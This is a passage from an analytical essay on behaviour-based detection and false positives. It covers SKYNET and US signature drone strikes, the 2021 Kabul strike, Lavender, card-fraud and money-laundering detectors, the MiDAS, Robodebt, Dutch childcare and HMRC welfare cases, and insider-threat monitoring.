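The slides give little reason to think the top 500 contained many couriers, though. For each version of the software, the analysts reported the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by each held-out courier's place in the ranking. For the version trained on known couriers, it was about 1/10. If one of the seven held-out couriers had come first, the average would have been at least 1/7, so at least one of the 100,000 random phones must have outscored every courier. One phone in 100,000 is about 550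 in 55 million, so even the best-placed courier might have missed the top 500. The version with the added phones had a better false-positive rate but a lower average, 1/14.

Ars Technica suggested that the scores might have helped to select targets for drone strikes, and its report led to headlines about software killing innocent people. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". He was not talking specifically about SKYNET, and no published document connects a SKYNET score to a strike. Drone strikes also cannot have killed everyone the software would have flagged. Popular Science put the total killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far fewer than the 99,000 people the software would have wrongly flagged at the first threshold.

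Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says metadata analysis was much more likely to be one of several sources available to the people who chose targets. It still considers this dangerous, because the US put far more effort into tools for identifying targets than for confirming that somebody is a civilian. Ball argued that a score near the threshold falls far short of proof "beyond a reasonable doubt".

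Zaidan sued the US government, claiming that SKYNET had led officials to put him on a list of people to be killed. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed his claim as speculation, noting that he had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the US had targeted. The judge let a second journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue his case because he had narrowly survived five air attacks in Syria. But Techdirt reports that the same judge later ended that case too, after the government invoked the state secrets privilege. The lack of any known link between SKYNET and a strike is therefore weak evidence that there was none. More is public about the signature strikes the US carried out, which targeted unidentified people because their behaviour fitted a profile.

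## Signature strikes and machine-made target lists

The US carried out signature strikes against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Pakistan, and later in Yemen, alongside personality strikes, in which the attackers know who they are trying to kill. According to ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen*, signature strikes, whose targets are unidentified, may have been the majority. Signature strikes relied heavily on pattern-of-life analysis, in which analysts use drone video and other intelligence to learn what people routinely do.

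### What counted as a signature

The Obama administration did not discuss signature strikes publicly, so the known criteria come from remarks by mostly anonymous officials. In 2010, officials described a strike on a compound where unknown people were assembling a car bomb. Others mentioned travel into or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, large groups of armed men, and convoys that looked like those of leaders on the run. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, gave the example of armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, said the definition was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40".

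These signs differ greatly in strength. Building a car bomb is strong evidence because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to do it. But if men aged 20 to 40 make up about 15% of a population, being one of them has a likelihood ratio of at most about 7, even if every militant is in that group. Carrying a rifle adds little where many ordinary men carry one. The reported rules for Yemen were stricter, and officials there often said they needed evidence of a plot against Americans. Officials also said that strikes in Pakistan followed days of surveillance, and that the targets' actions over time had made the threat obvious.

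*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) describes how a strike was approved. Analysts assessed the evidence, and an intelligence officer presented it to a commander. Software estimated how many civilians the strike might kill, a lawyer reviewed the plan, and the strike needed political authorisation. Drone operators could influence the decision because they had watched the target for a long time, but Raman and colleagues judge that the operators had less influence than the analysts, who had less than the intelligence officer.

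The law sets no numerical threshold for any of these people. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) explains that international humanitarian law requires "reasonable" certainty that a target is military, a standard experts describe in different ways. Voss, a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, warns that imagery cannot show the precise reasons for a movement, although intercepted messages or informants may give some indication.

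### Counting the dead

The most widely used casualty figures come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that compiled them from press reports and official statements. The University of Cincinnati's *Secret War* cites the Bureau's count of at least 430 US drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2018, which killed between 2,515 and 4,026 people. Raman and colleagues used the midpoints of the Bureau's estimates, which total about 3,270 deaths, including 697 civilians, or 21%. Their text gives a range of 335 to 636 civilian deaths, which does not match their table. *Silent Casualties*, from the Pakistani defence institute ISSRA, gives about 225 civilian casualties in 453 strikes in Yemen between 2002 and 2018.

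The 79% figure for Pakistan includes everyone killed whom the reports did not count as a civilian, so it does not establish how many of the dead were militants or how precise the targeting was. According to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, nobody was really keeping track, so researchers had to extrapolate from Western and Pakistani news stories. If a man was killed because he looked like a militant from the air, an official might describe him to a reporter as a militant for the same reason. Civilian deaths can also make targeting look worse than it was, because a child who dies beside a correctly identified commander is a civilian casualty but was not wrongly identified as a target.

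Lewis (2014), in *Improving Lethal Action*, a review for the US research organisation CNA, graded the campaigns on how well they killed the senior leaders they targeted and reduced civilian casualties. Between 2012 and 2014, the only campaign to improve on both in any year was Pakistan's, in 2013. In Yemen, success against senior leaders fell throughout the period, and the rate of civilian casualties rose in 2013 and 2014. The grades compare each year with the one before, so a campaign could earn a good grade while performing badly. They also rely on public data, and Lewis urged the government to let an independent team repeat the exercise with government records. An earlier CNA paper, *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, had found that public data indicated more civilian casualties than official statements suggested.

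The New York Times sued for the Pentagon's assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866. Its reporters also visited about 100 strike sites, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their findings. The military had accepted 216 of the 1,311 reports as credible. According to its records, misidentifying civilians as fighters played a part in 4% of cases. At the sites the reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

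The reporters did not choose the sites at random, so the 17% is rough. But the official figure is probably too low, because the military rarely checked in a way that could reveal a misidentification. Its investigators visited the site in one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. The unit that carried out the strike often investigated it too. In January 2017 a strike on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul hit three family homes and killed 16 people. The military rejected the report of civilian deaths because its 82 seconds of video showed no civilians, and did not accept it until September 2020.

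Many of the misread signs were ordinary behaviour. Five men riding motorcycles "in formation" were thought to be about to attack, but they were only riding motorcycles. White bags at an "explosives factory" most likely held cotton. Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian harm, describes a 2017 strike on a vehicle that was targeted because of its speed. Officials who watched the footage afterwards quickly identified the dead as children.

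### Demanding more certainty

In May 2013, President Obama announced a stricter rule for strikes outside declared war zones. It replaced the earlier standard of "reasonable certainty" with near certainty that the target was the right person and that no civilians would be hurt. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat, and capture had to be infeasible.

Raman and colleagues estimated the standard's effect on civilian deaths in Pakistan using a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend to the months before a change and another to the months after it, then measures the jump between them. They placed the change in July 2011 because officials told them the standard was already coming into use by then, and a statistical search for breaks in the casualty data found one at about the same date. The totals and monthly rates below come from their paper, and the other figures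 are calculated from them.

| | Before July 2011 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Strikes per month | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Reported deaths | 2,256 | 1,014 |
| Reported civilian deaths | 607 | 90 |
| Civilians as a share of deaths | 27% | 9% |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Other deaths per strike | 6.3 | 5.5 |

They estimate that the standard prevented about 320 civilian deaths in total, or about 12 a month, which is roughly the monthly average before the change.

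Civilian deaths clearly fell, but the evidence that the new standard caused the fall is weaker. Under the most cautious of the paper's three error calculations, a drop this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Using four years of data on each side of the chosen date gives a smaller drop and raises that probability to 14%. The figures for individual strikes show no clear break. Choosing the date partly by looking for a break in the casualties also tends to exaggerate the effect, much as choosing a detector's threshold on the test data exaggerates its accuracy. A few very deadly strikes shortly before the chosen date could also account for much of the drop. One candidate is the March 2011 attack on a meeting of elders at Datta Khel, which reportedly killed dozens of people.

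In a defence of the campaign, War on the Rocks credits the near-certainty rule, but also better drones, more analysts and linguists, and improved systems for combining intelligence. Raman and colleagues reply that better technology could still kill civilians under the looser standard. They also acknowledge that militants may have changed their behaviour and that the most dangerous leaders were already dead.

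Raising a detector's threshold normally means missing more threats. Lushenko, in *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes*, writes that "no such trade-off exists" in reducing civilian deaths from US counterterrorism strikes. The study found no sudden drop in strikes or combatant deaths at the chosen date. But both were lower afterwards, with reported non-civilian deaths falling from about 32 a month to 17. This may be because there were fewer militants left to find. Casualty data cannot rule out that the US missed more threats, because they do not include militants whom it spared and who later attacked someone.

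However, part of the improvement may have come with little or no increase in the number of militants who escaped. Requiring near certainty that no bystanders will be harmed encourages attackers to wait until the target is alone, which saves lives without changing who counts as a target. It does not protect a harmless man whom analysts have mistaken for a militant. For him, the important change was the move from signatures towards positive identification, which demanded better evidence as well as a higher threshold.

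### Eight hours in Kabul

Commanders regarded the US strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 as self-defence, so the looser standard applied. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghans at the airport during the US withdrawal. According to U.S. Central Command (2021), which was responsible for the strike, more than 60 intelligence reports of further threats arrived in the 36 hours before it. Some of the reports supported one another, others conflicted, and a white Toyota Corolla appeared in them repeatedly.

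As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the military believed Islamic State planners were using. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 that morning. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer who worked for a California-based aid group. The table combines Central Command's timeline with accounts of the day from Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* and Khan's *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (2023). Khan obtained part of the military's first investigation for the New York Times.

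| Time | What the drones showed | How the military read it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The car stops at the compound and the men collect a bag | Contact with the Islamic State, with a bag like one used in the airport attack | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop from his boss's home |
| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs at another compound | A possible match for a new report of an Islamic State cell leader dropping off supplies | They were at the aid group's office |
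| 14:00–15:47 | Men carefully load the car | Explosives | They were loading water for Ahmadi's family |
| Through the day | The car makes many stops | An "erratic route" to avoid surveillance | Ahmadi was running errands and driving colleagues |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a walled courtyard 3 km from the airport and a man approaches | A staging site and an accomplice | Ahmadi had come home, where a cousin was in the courtyard |

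At 16:53 a missile hit the car. It killed Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children.

The first stop was the only strong evidence against him, and only if the military was right about the building. Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan. Bombers may carry bags, load jugs carefully and make many stops, but so do delivery drivers and people with unreliable water supplies, so these signs have likelihood ratios close to 1. The team treated each as further confirmation. It had more than 60 reports to compare against eight hours of video, so it would probably have found some match for any driver.

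Watching for longer did not correct the mistake because the team did not know that one of the stops was the office of an American aid group. According to one person the military interviewed, new intelligence indicated that the attack would not come until the next day. That was a good reason to keep gathering evidence, but the team feared losing track of the car.

The tip about a white Toyota may have been correct. The next day, militants fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the supposed compound. If that was the car in the reports, the analysts had good intelligence but followed the wrong vehicle.

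A large second blast, probably from a gas tank, followed the strike. Witnesses took it as evidence of a bomb, which seemed to prove the team right. Within three hours, analysts had concluded that at least three children were dead, yet three days later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the Times published evidence from security cameras and interviews.

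The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises the official review, for which Lieutenant General Sami Said's team questioned 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. The review found no violation of law. It blamed "execution errors" combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* adds that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed in time.

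Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, such as assigning someone to argue against the team's theory. He also called the strike unique and warned against drawing wider conclusions from it. Central Command likewise argued that future strikes would allow more time to study a target's pattern of life.

More time helps if it brings in new kinds of evidence, but the Times found misidentification just as often in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones. According to one of the articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes, the military watched a suspected chemical weapons plant in Mosul for weeks in 2016 and saw ten children playing nearby. Officers decided that the children were only passing through. They overruled an official from the US aid agency who objected that the children probably lived there, and the strike killed a family of 21.

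### Lavender

*Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign* (Abraham, April 2024), first published by +972 Magazine, described a system that automated much of this work in Gaza. The article's main evidence was interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. The sources said that a program called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics of militants they matched. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims, reports that as many as 37,000 people were on Lavender's list at one point and that intelligence staff knew the system was only 90% accurate.

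Abraham's sources said that percentage came from a manual check of several hundred people whom the system had marked, so it is an estimate of precision rather than a false-positive rate. The length of the list is consistent with this, since a false-positive rate of 10% would have put more than 200,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people on it. If the precision was 90%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly included.

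A precision of 90% is very high compared with the detectors in earlier sections, partly because militants were far more common in Gaza than terrorists are in most populations. But the figure depends on the accuracy of the manual check, which may have relied on some of the same intelligence as the program. It is also an average, and probably more than one in ten of the people who only just made the list were harmless. A decision to kill should depend on the chance that the particular person is a militant.

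Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, according to the sources in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 people in about five working weeks. The check could remove women listed by mistake, but not men whom the program had mistaken for militants. If half of the wrongly listed people were women, it would raise precision from 90% to about 95%, and if only a tenth were, to 91%.

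The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it directs strikes "only towards military targets and military operatives". Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military's statement did not deny that Lavender exists. The military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify terrorists.

The disagreement is largely about the second stage. If analysts independently investigated each person, as the military maintains, they could still discard Lavender's errors. If the sources are right about the 20 seconds, the first screen effectively determined who was targeted. Lavender's accuracy could be the same in either case, and the military has not released the review records that would settle the question.

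### The defence and the missing data

A serious argument for behaviour-based targeting is that militants hide among civilians, capturing them is sometimes impossible, and waiting for proof of identity can let an attack go ahead. The public also never sees the attacks that a strike prevented. After the Kabul strike, Central Command's General Kenneth McKenzie said, "it's very difficult to prove the negative."

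The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2021) also found that Central Command had followed official targeting procedures but could improve its assessment of civilian casualties. Following these procedures is weak evidence of accuracy. The Kabul review likewise found no violation of law in a strike that killed only civilians.

The public record contradicts some of the stronger official claims. In April 2016 the Pentagon was reporting that strikes in Iraq and Syria had killed 25,000 Islamic State fighters and only 21 civilians. A strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija in June 2015 had killed as many as 70 civilians, according to the military's own investigation.

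But critics cannot calculate an error rate from the record either. The Times started with strikes that people said had harmed civilians, so its 17% cannot be applied to the more than 50,000 US airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Measuring precision would require a random sample of all strikes and independent identification of the dead. Measuring the harm caused by not striking would require following suspects whom the drones watched but did not attack. The military has such cases from Kabul, where McKenzie said it tracked many other people, though none as closely as Ahmadi. Knowing how many of them were harmless would help show how unusual his day looked.

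The US government has published no such study. Lewis, who wrote the CNA review, tried to analyse the Pentagon's casualty files as a group for a 2018 military study. He told the Times that almost all of his findings were cut. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is classified.

In August 2022 the Pentagon announced reforms intended to reduce confirmation bias and misidentification. In May 2023 it said it had struck a senior al-Qaeda leader in Syria. Rescue workers identified the dead man as Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer killed alongside his sheep, and Airwars reports that a US official later admitted the military was no longer confident it had killed an al-Qaeda leader. One case is not enough to judge whether the reforms reduced mistakes, and the military has not published the figures needed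 to do so.

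## Fraud detection in banks and in welfare agencies

Banks have much of the evidence that the military lacks. When a detector misses a stolen card, the cardholder usually sees the charge and complains, so the bank learns of the mistake. Card fraud also happens often enough to supply thousands of examples, and a text message or phone call can usually correct a wrongly refused payment. Card fraud should therefore be among the easiest threats to detect from behaviour.

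### Payment cards

Even in banking, the base rate of fraud is low. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024 at €4.2 billion, or about 0.002% of the value of payments, including large bank transfers. In the card data used to test *SecureBank* (2025), a design for bank security, 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent.

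Bank staff can check very few card transactions. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system with about 200,000 transactions a day and investigators who could check only 100 cards. If 0.17% of those transactions were fraudulent, there would be about 340 frauds a day. Even if all 100 checked cards had fraudulent transactions, investigators would catch less than a third of the frauds, unless thieves used the same cards repeatedly. Software therefore has to refuse many suspicious payments without waiting for an analyst.

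The labels also arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured a working system in which the bank had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards an hour after the first fraud and 30% after a day. Most of the rest took up to ten days. The system with 100 daily checks handles this delay by combining two classifiers, one trained on investigators' recent verdicts and the other on older transactions whose labels have had time to arrive. *FAA Framework* (2025) reports that banks also routinely send analysts some randomly chosen transactions to find kinds of fraud that the detector doesn't recognise.

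Companies rarely publish how well their deployed systems perform. The bank Revolut reports only relative improvements because absolute figures are "commercially sensitive" (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, *PRAGMA*, 2026). Stripe, a payments company, says that a new model raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on its largest customers from 59% to 97%. In these attacks, criminals make thousands of small charges to find out which stolen cards still work. WhiteSight, a financial technology newsletter, repeats Stripe's statement that false declines did not rise, but this statement does not give the false-positive rate itself.

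In a more informative test, *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) replayed nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in the order they happened. Of the 16,140 payments, 813 were fraudulent. The paper compared CatBoost, a conventional model built from decision trees, with a system in which a language model uses the customer's recent payments to rate the risk of each new one from 1 to 5. The system blocks payments rated 4 or 5. Once a week, a second language model analyses past mistakes and proposes rules for borderline cases, and ordinary software adopts a rule only if past outcomes support it.

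The paper gives precision and recall only as differences from CatBoost's, but it also gives the share of payments each system blocked, which is enough to work out the actual figures. The number of frauds a system catches equals its precision times the number of payments it blocks, and also its recall times the total number of frauds, 813. Applying this to CatBoost and to a language-model system that blocked a different share of payments gives two equations for CatBoost's precision and recall. Solving them gives about 32% for both, whichever of the paper's language-model systems is used.

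The table sets these results beside two offline tests, SecureBank's and one from *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026).

| Test | Fraud in the test data | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBank | 0.17% | 77% | 71% | 0.05% |
| Topological Fraud Detection | 3.4% | 28% | 86% | 0.17% |
| Coinbase, CatBoost | 5.0% | 32% | 32% | 3.6% |
| Coinbase, full SR-Fraud system | 5.0% | 44% | 37% | 4.1% |

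Coinbase's results look much worse, but the frauds in its sample were probably harder to catch. Labels come mainly from customers disputing payments that went through, so the sample presumably leaves out most of the frauds Coinbase had already blocked. On the other hand, the sample includes only some of Coinbase's legitimate payments, and the same system's precision would be lower if it screened all of them.

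Late labels weakened detection in the eighth week, which included a coordinated attack of 206 small frauds. Periodic retraining raised the share of fraud CatBoost caught by only 9 percentage points, because its latest version predated the attack. The full system caught 42 points more than the original CatBoost, mostly because the language model could recognise the burst from recent payments without labelled examples.

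Card fraud reverses the usual verification bias. The bank hears about the frauds it missed, but its records don't show whether a blocked payment was legitimate, because that payment never went through. Tan and colleagues had to estimate wrongful blocks from similar payments that the system had allowed. When they let the language model keep free-form notes on past outcomes, the version with GPT-5.4 blocked 41% of all payments, at a precision of about 7%. They attribute this to overly broad patterns in the notes. One-sided feedback may also have contributed, since missed frauds are much easier to see than wrongful blocks.

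At a precision of 37%, nearly two in three blocked payments are legitimate. Blocking can still be worthwhile under Elkan's cost rule, because a wrongful block does little harm and the customer can usually reverse it. These advantages are weaker when criminals persuade people to send the money themselves, a growing type of fraud. The account holder then makes the payment, often from their usual phone, and may insist it is genuine when the bank calls.

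### Money-laundering alerts

Banks must also look for customers who launder money, but they rarely learn whether their suspicions were right. Laundering doesn't leave a strange charge on a statement for a customer to report. If an analyst thinks an alert is serious, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with a government agency, which seldom tells the bank what happened next. Laws against "tipping off" generally forbid the bank to tell the customer about the report, so it can't resolve the question by discussing its suspicion openly with them.

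Articles about this work often claim that 90–95% of the alerts are false. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* puts the figure at over 95%, in a passage that cites Global Investigations Review, a legal journal. The claim dates back to at least 2017, when Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a detection software company's site, attributed it to a report by the accounting firm PwC.

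The number is plausible, but it is hard to see how anyone could have measured it without knowing which of the customers whose alerts were closed were really innocent. At best it is probably the share of alerts that analysts decided not to report, and it must also vary with each bank's thresholds. Furst describes a common complaint that a software upgrade raised monthly alerts from a few hundred to thousands, an increase that presumably had little to do with any change in the customers.

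A detector may be useful even if 95% of its alerts are false. If one case in 10,000 involves laundering, a precision of 5% means that an alert multiplies the odds of laundering by more than 500. Such a detector would be a good first screen if the second stage could tell true alerts from false ones.

Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious-transaction reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006. If banks report 5–10% of their alerts, roughly one alert in 100 to 200 leads to an investigation. The 10% figure doesn't measure the precision of the reports, because an agency may lack the staff to pursue a good one or may use it years later in another case. But banks have good reason to report when in doubt, since they risk a large fine for failing to report a launderer and very little for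 reporting an honest customer.

### Averaged wages in Michigan and Australia

A welfare agency can often check whether a flag is right by asking the claimant. Several agencies have instead treated a mismatch between two sets of records as proof, and left the claimant to disprove it.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to find fraud and set penalties. MiDAS looked for people who seemed to have earned wages in weeks when they claimed benefits. When an employer had reported only a quarterly total, the agency spread it evenly over the quarter. Someone who lost a job in mid-February therefore appeared to still be earning in March.

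Small differences in bookkeeping could also lead to a fraud finding. Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, describes a woman named Martin whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment to fill in her weekly reports, but her employer reported what she earned each week. The figures didn't match, and MiDAS issued a fraud finding against her without human review. It took her a year and a half to win her case.

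The agency later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. The first two rows below come from *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017).

| Who decided that it was fraud | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer flagged the case | 22,589 | 44% |
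| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from earlier in the review, when the agency had checked 22,427 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017). Investigators were wrong less often, although the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. They were still wrong nearly half the time, partly because they relied on the same averaged wages. Partway through the review of the investigators' cases, averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

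The agency said that in most of the reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. If so, MiDAS often identified overpayments correctly. But its records contained almost nothing about what the recipients had known or intended.

The burden of proof fell on the accused, which made these mistakes worse. Michigan's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Meanwhile the state seized wages and tax refunds. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated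 System Finally Settled* (2024).

The agency said in its defence that appeals often bring out facts it had never received. It also upheld about 18,700 of the fraud findings when it reviewed them. Checking too little is expensive too. Michigan paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic, according to the Detroit Free Press.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with tax records and asked them to explain any difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the department divided the total wages reported by the employer evenly over the fortnights the person had supposedly worked, according to the royal commission's findings (reproduced by Self-Employed Australia).

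Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. If the employer reports that the job lasted all year, the averaging formula assigns A$500 to every fortnight. The student appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. An expert who examined averaging for the royal commission wrote in The Conversation that it assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and others without standard full-time hours.

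The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so some people had to account for pay from many years earlier. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, others could not respond because of disability or distress, and the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging.

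The government claimed A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these totals because, after the scheme was found unlawful, the government cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, including those of people who had been overpaid. In 2020 it agreed to a settlement that The New Daily (2023) puts at A$1.2 billion.

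### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used software to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong, and lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score. Officials then checked the riskiest applications by hand. A parent who could not document a small part of the childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused the parent an ordinary repayment plan.

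A parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It had first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and it later recognised more than 30,000. The software's error rate can't be calculated from these counts, because many of the parents came under suspicion in another way, when investigators targeted everyone who used a particular childcare agency. The harm also depended heavily on the repayment rule. With a more accurate score, fewer honest parents would have been checked, but those who were checked and had a missing receipt would still have owed a full year's benefit.

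### Travel records and child benefit in the UK

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, most of whom lose it if they move abroad. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office (the interior ministry) a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified those whose airline records suggested they had been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) compares that pilot with the larger rollout that followed.

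The travel records were good evidence. Of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated in the pilot, 54% were ineligible, compared with about 1% of the whole sample. A match therefore multiplied the odds of being ineligible by about 100, or somewhat less if the records missed some people who had left.

HMRC knew that the records could not prove residence on their own. In the pilot, experienced staff first removed people who still had a job in the UK, then suspended the other families' payments and asked for proof. When the rollout began in August 2025, those staff weren't available, and HMRC judged the employment check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. It dropped the check, and by October it had suspended payments to 23,794 families. The data also covered absences over five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

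| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 34% | 37% |
| Cleared by employment records | 13%, before any suspension | 22%, after suspension |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0% | 3% |

Without the check, 5,327 families lost their payments although HMRC's records could have cleared them. Other families had cancelled a trip, or had flown out and come home by ferry or train. People in Northern Ireland often fly from Belfast and return through Dublin and across the land border, which leaves no record of their return. Of the 826 claimants the rule flagged in Northern Ireland, 744 were eligible, so its precision there was about 10%.

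Families had a month to produce travel tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a medical summary. For trips to most European countries, they also received a 14-page form with 73 questions. If they didn't reply, HMRC ended their payments.

The measured error rate changed sharply as cases closed. GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* reported that HMRC's chief executive had told MPs that about 5% of those targeted had so far turned out to be genuine cases. In a later letter, the same chief executive reported that only 8% of closed cases were ineligible in December 2025, but 41% were by February 2026 and 39% by July (Marks, 2026). Eligible families had hurried to get their money back, while HMRC took longer to close the cases of people who had moved away or never answered.

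Even the 39% is uncertain. It may include eligible families who didn't reply, and it may leave out ineligible ones who kept their benefit because HMRC began accepting confirmation by phone. It also isn't a fraud rate, since HMRC has consistently found that most overpayments happen because people haven't reported a change in their circumstances, and some of them may have forgotten.

HMRC had argued that the enquiries would affect under 1% of recipients and place a small administrative burden on honest ones. It preferred this to asking every family to reconfirm its claim regularly. Error and fraud in child benefit cost about £270 million a year. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half what it had expected for the year. The National Audit Office called the use of travel data innovative and said the experience should not deter HMRC from trying new methods.

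### Who pays for a false flag

Missed fraud and wrongful blocks both cost a card company money. It often has to refund the fraud, and a customer whose card is wrongly declined may use a different one next time. The company therefore has reason to measure both mistakes, even if wrongful blocks are harder to count. When a welfare agency stops a payment by mistake, it can still record a saving immediately, while the family loses the money. Similarly, when an AI company wrongly bans an account, much of the harm falls on the user.

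HMRC's performance figures covered ineligible claims and losses prevented, but HMRC could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited on average for their payments to resume. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation. It also paid the missing benefit in arrears, but this came too late for any parent who had needed the money for that week's food.

How quickly each agency acted on complaints also mattered. HMRC received so many calls in October 2025 that it changed the process within two to four weeks. Robodebt continued for almost three years after heavy public criticism in 2016.

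HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with largely the same kind of evidence, but changed how it responds to a flag. It restored the employment check and added ferry and rail records. Claimants now get a letter first, and their payments continue for at least a month while they reply. In almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July, the claimant was ineligible. More than 3,000 other cases were still open, so that share could change as much as the first one did.

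## Insider-threat detection and the people who review the alerts

An employer that suspects someone of stealing its secrets usually can't ask the person without alerting them, whereas HMRC could write to a family and ask where it lived. The employer therefore relies on computer records and on analysts who review whatever the software flags.

An insider threat is a person who uses authorised access to harm an organisation, for example through theft, sabotage, fraud or spying. Young, Memory and colleagues explain in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that such people are hard to find because they have permission to use the systems, may know how the organisation protects its information, and spend most of their time on ordinary work.

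### Comparing employees with themselves and their colleagues

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, describes a typical design. A program on each workstation records logins, emails, printing, websites visited and files opened. Other software condenses these records into user-days, each covering one employee's activity on one day. It then calculates more than 100 features for each user-day, such as how many files the employee copied to removable drives.

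Suppose an engineer copies 400 files to a USB drive on a Friday. The software can compare that day with the engineer's other days, which shows whether the engineer's behaviour has changed. It can also compare the engineer with everyone else that Friday, to allow for events that affect the whole company, such as an office move, or with colleagues in the same group, to allow for the kind of work the engineer does. In Senator and colleagues' tests, comparing an employee's day with their other days worked best.

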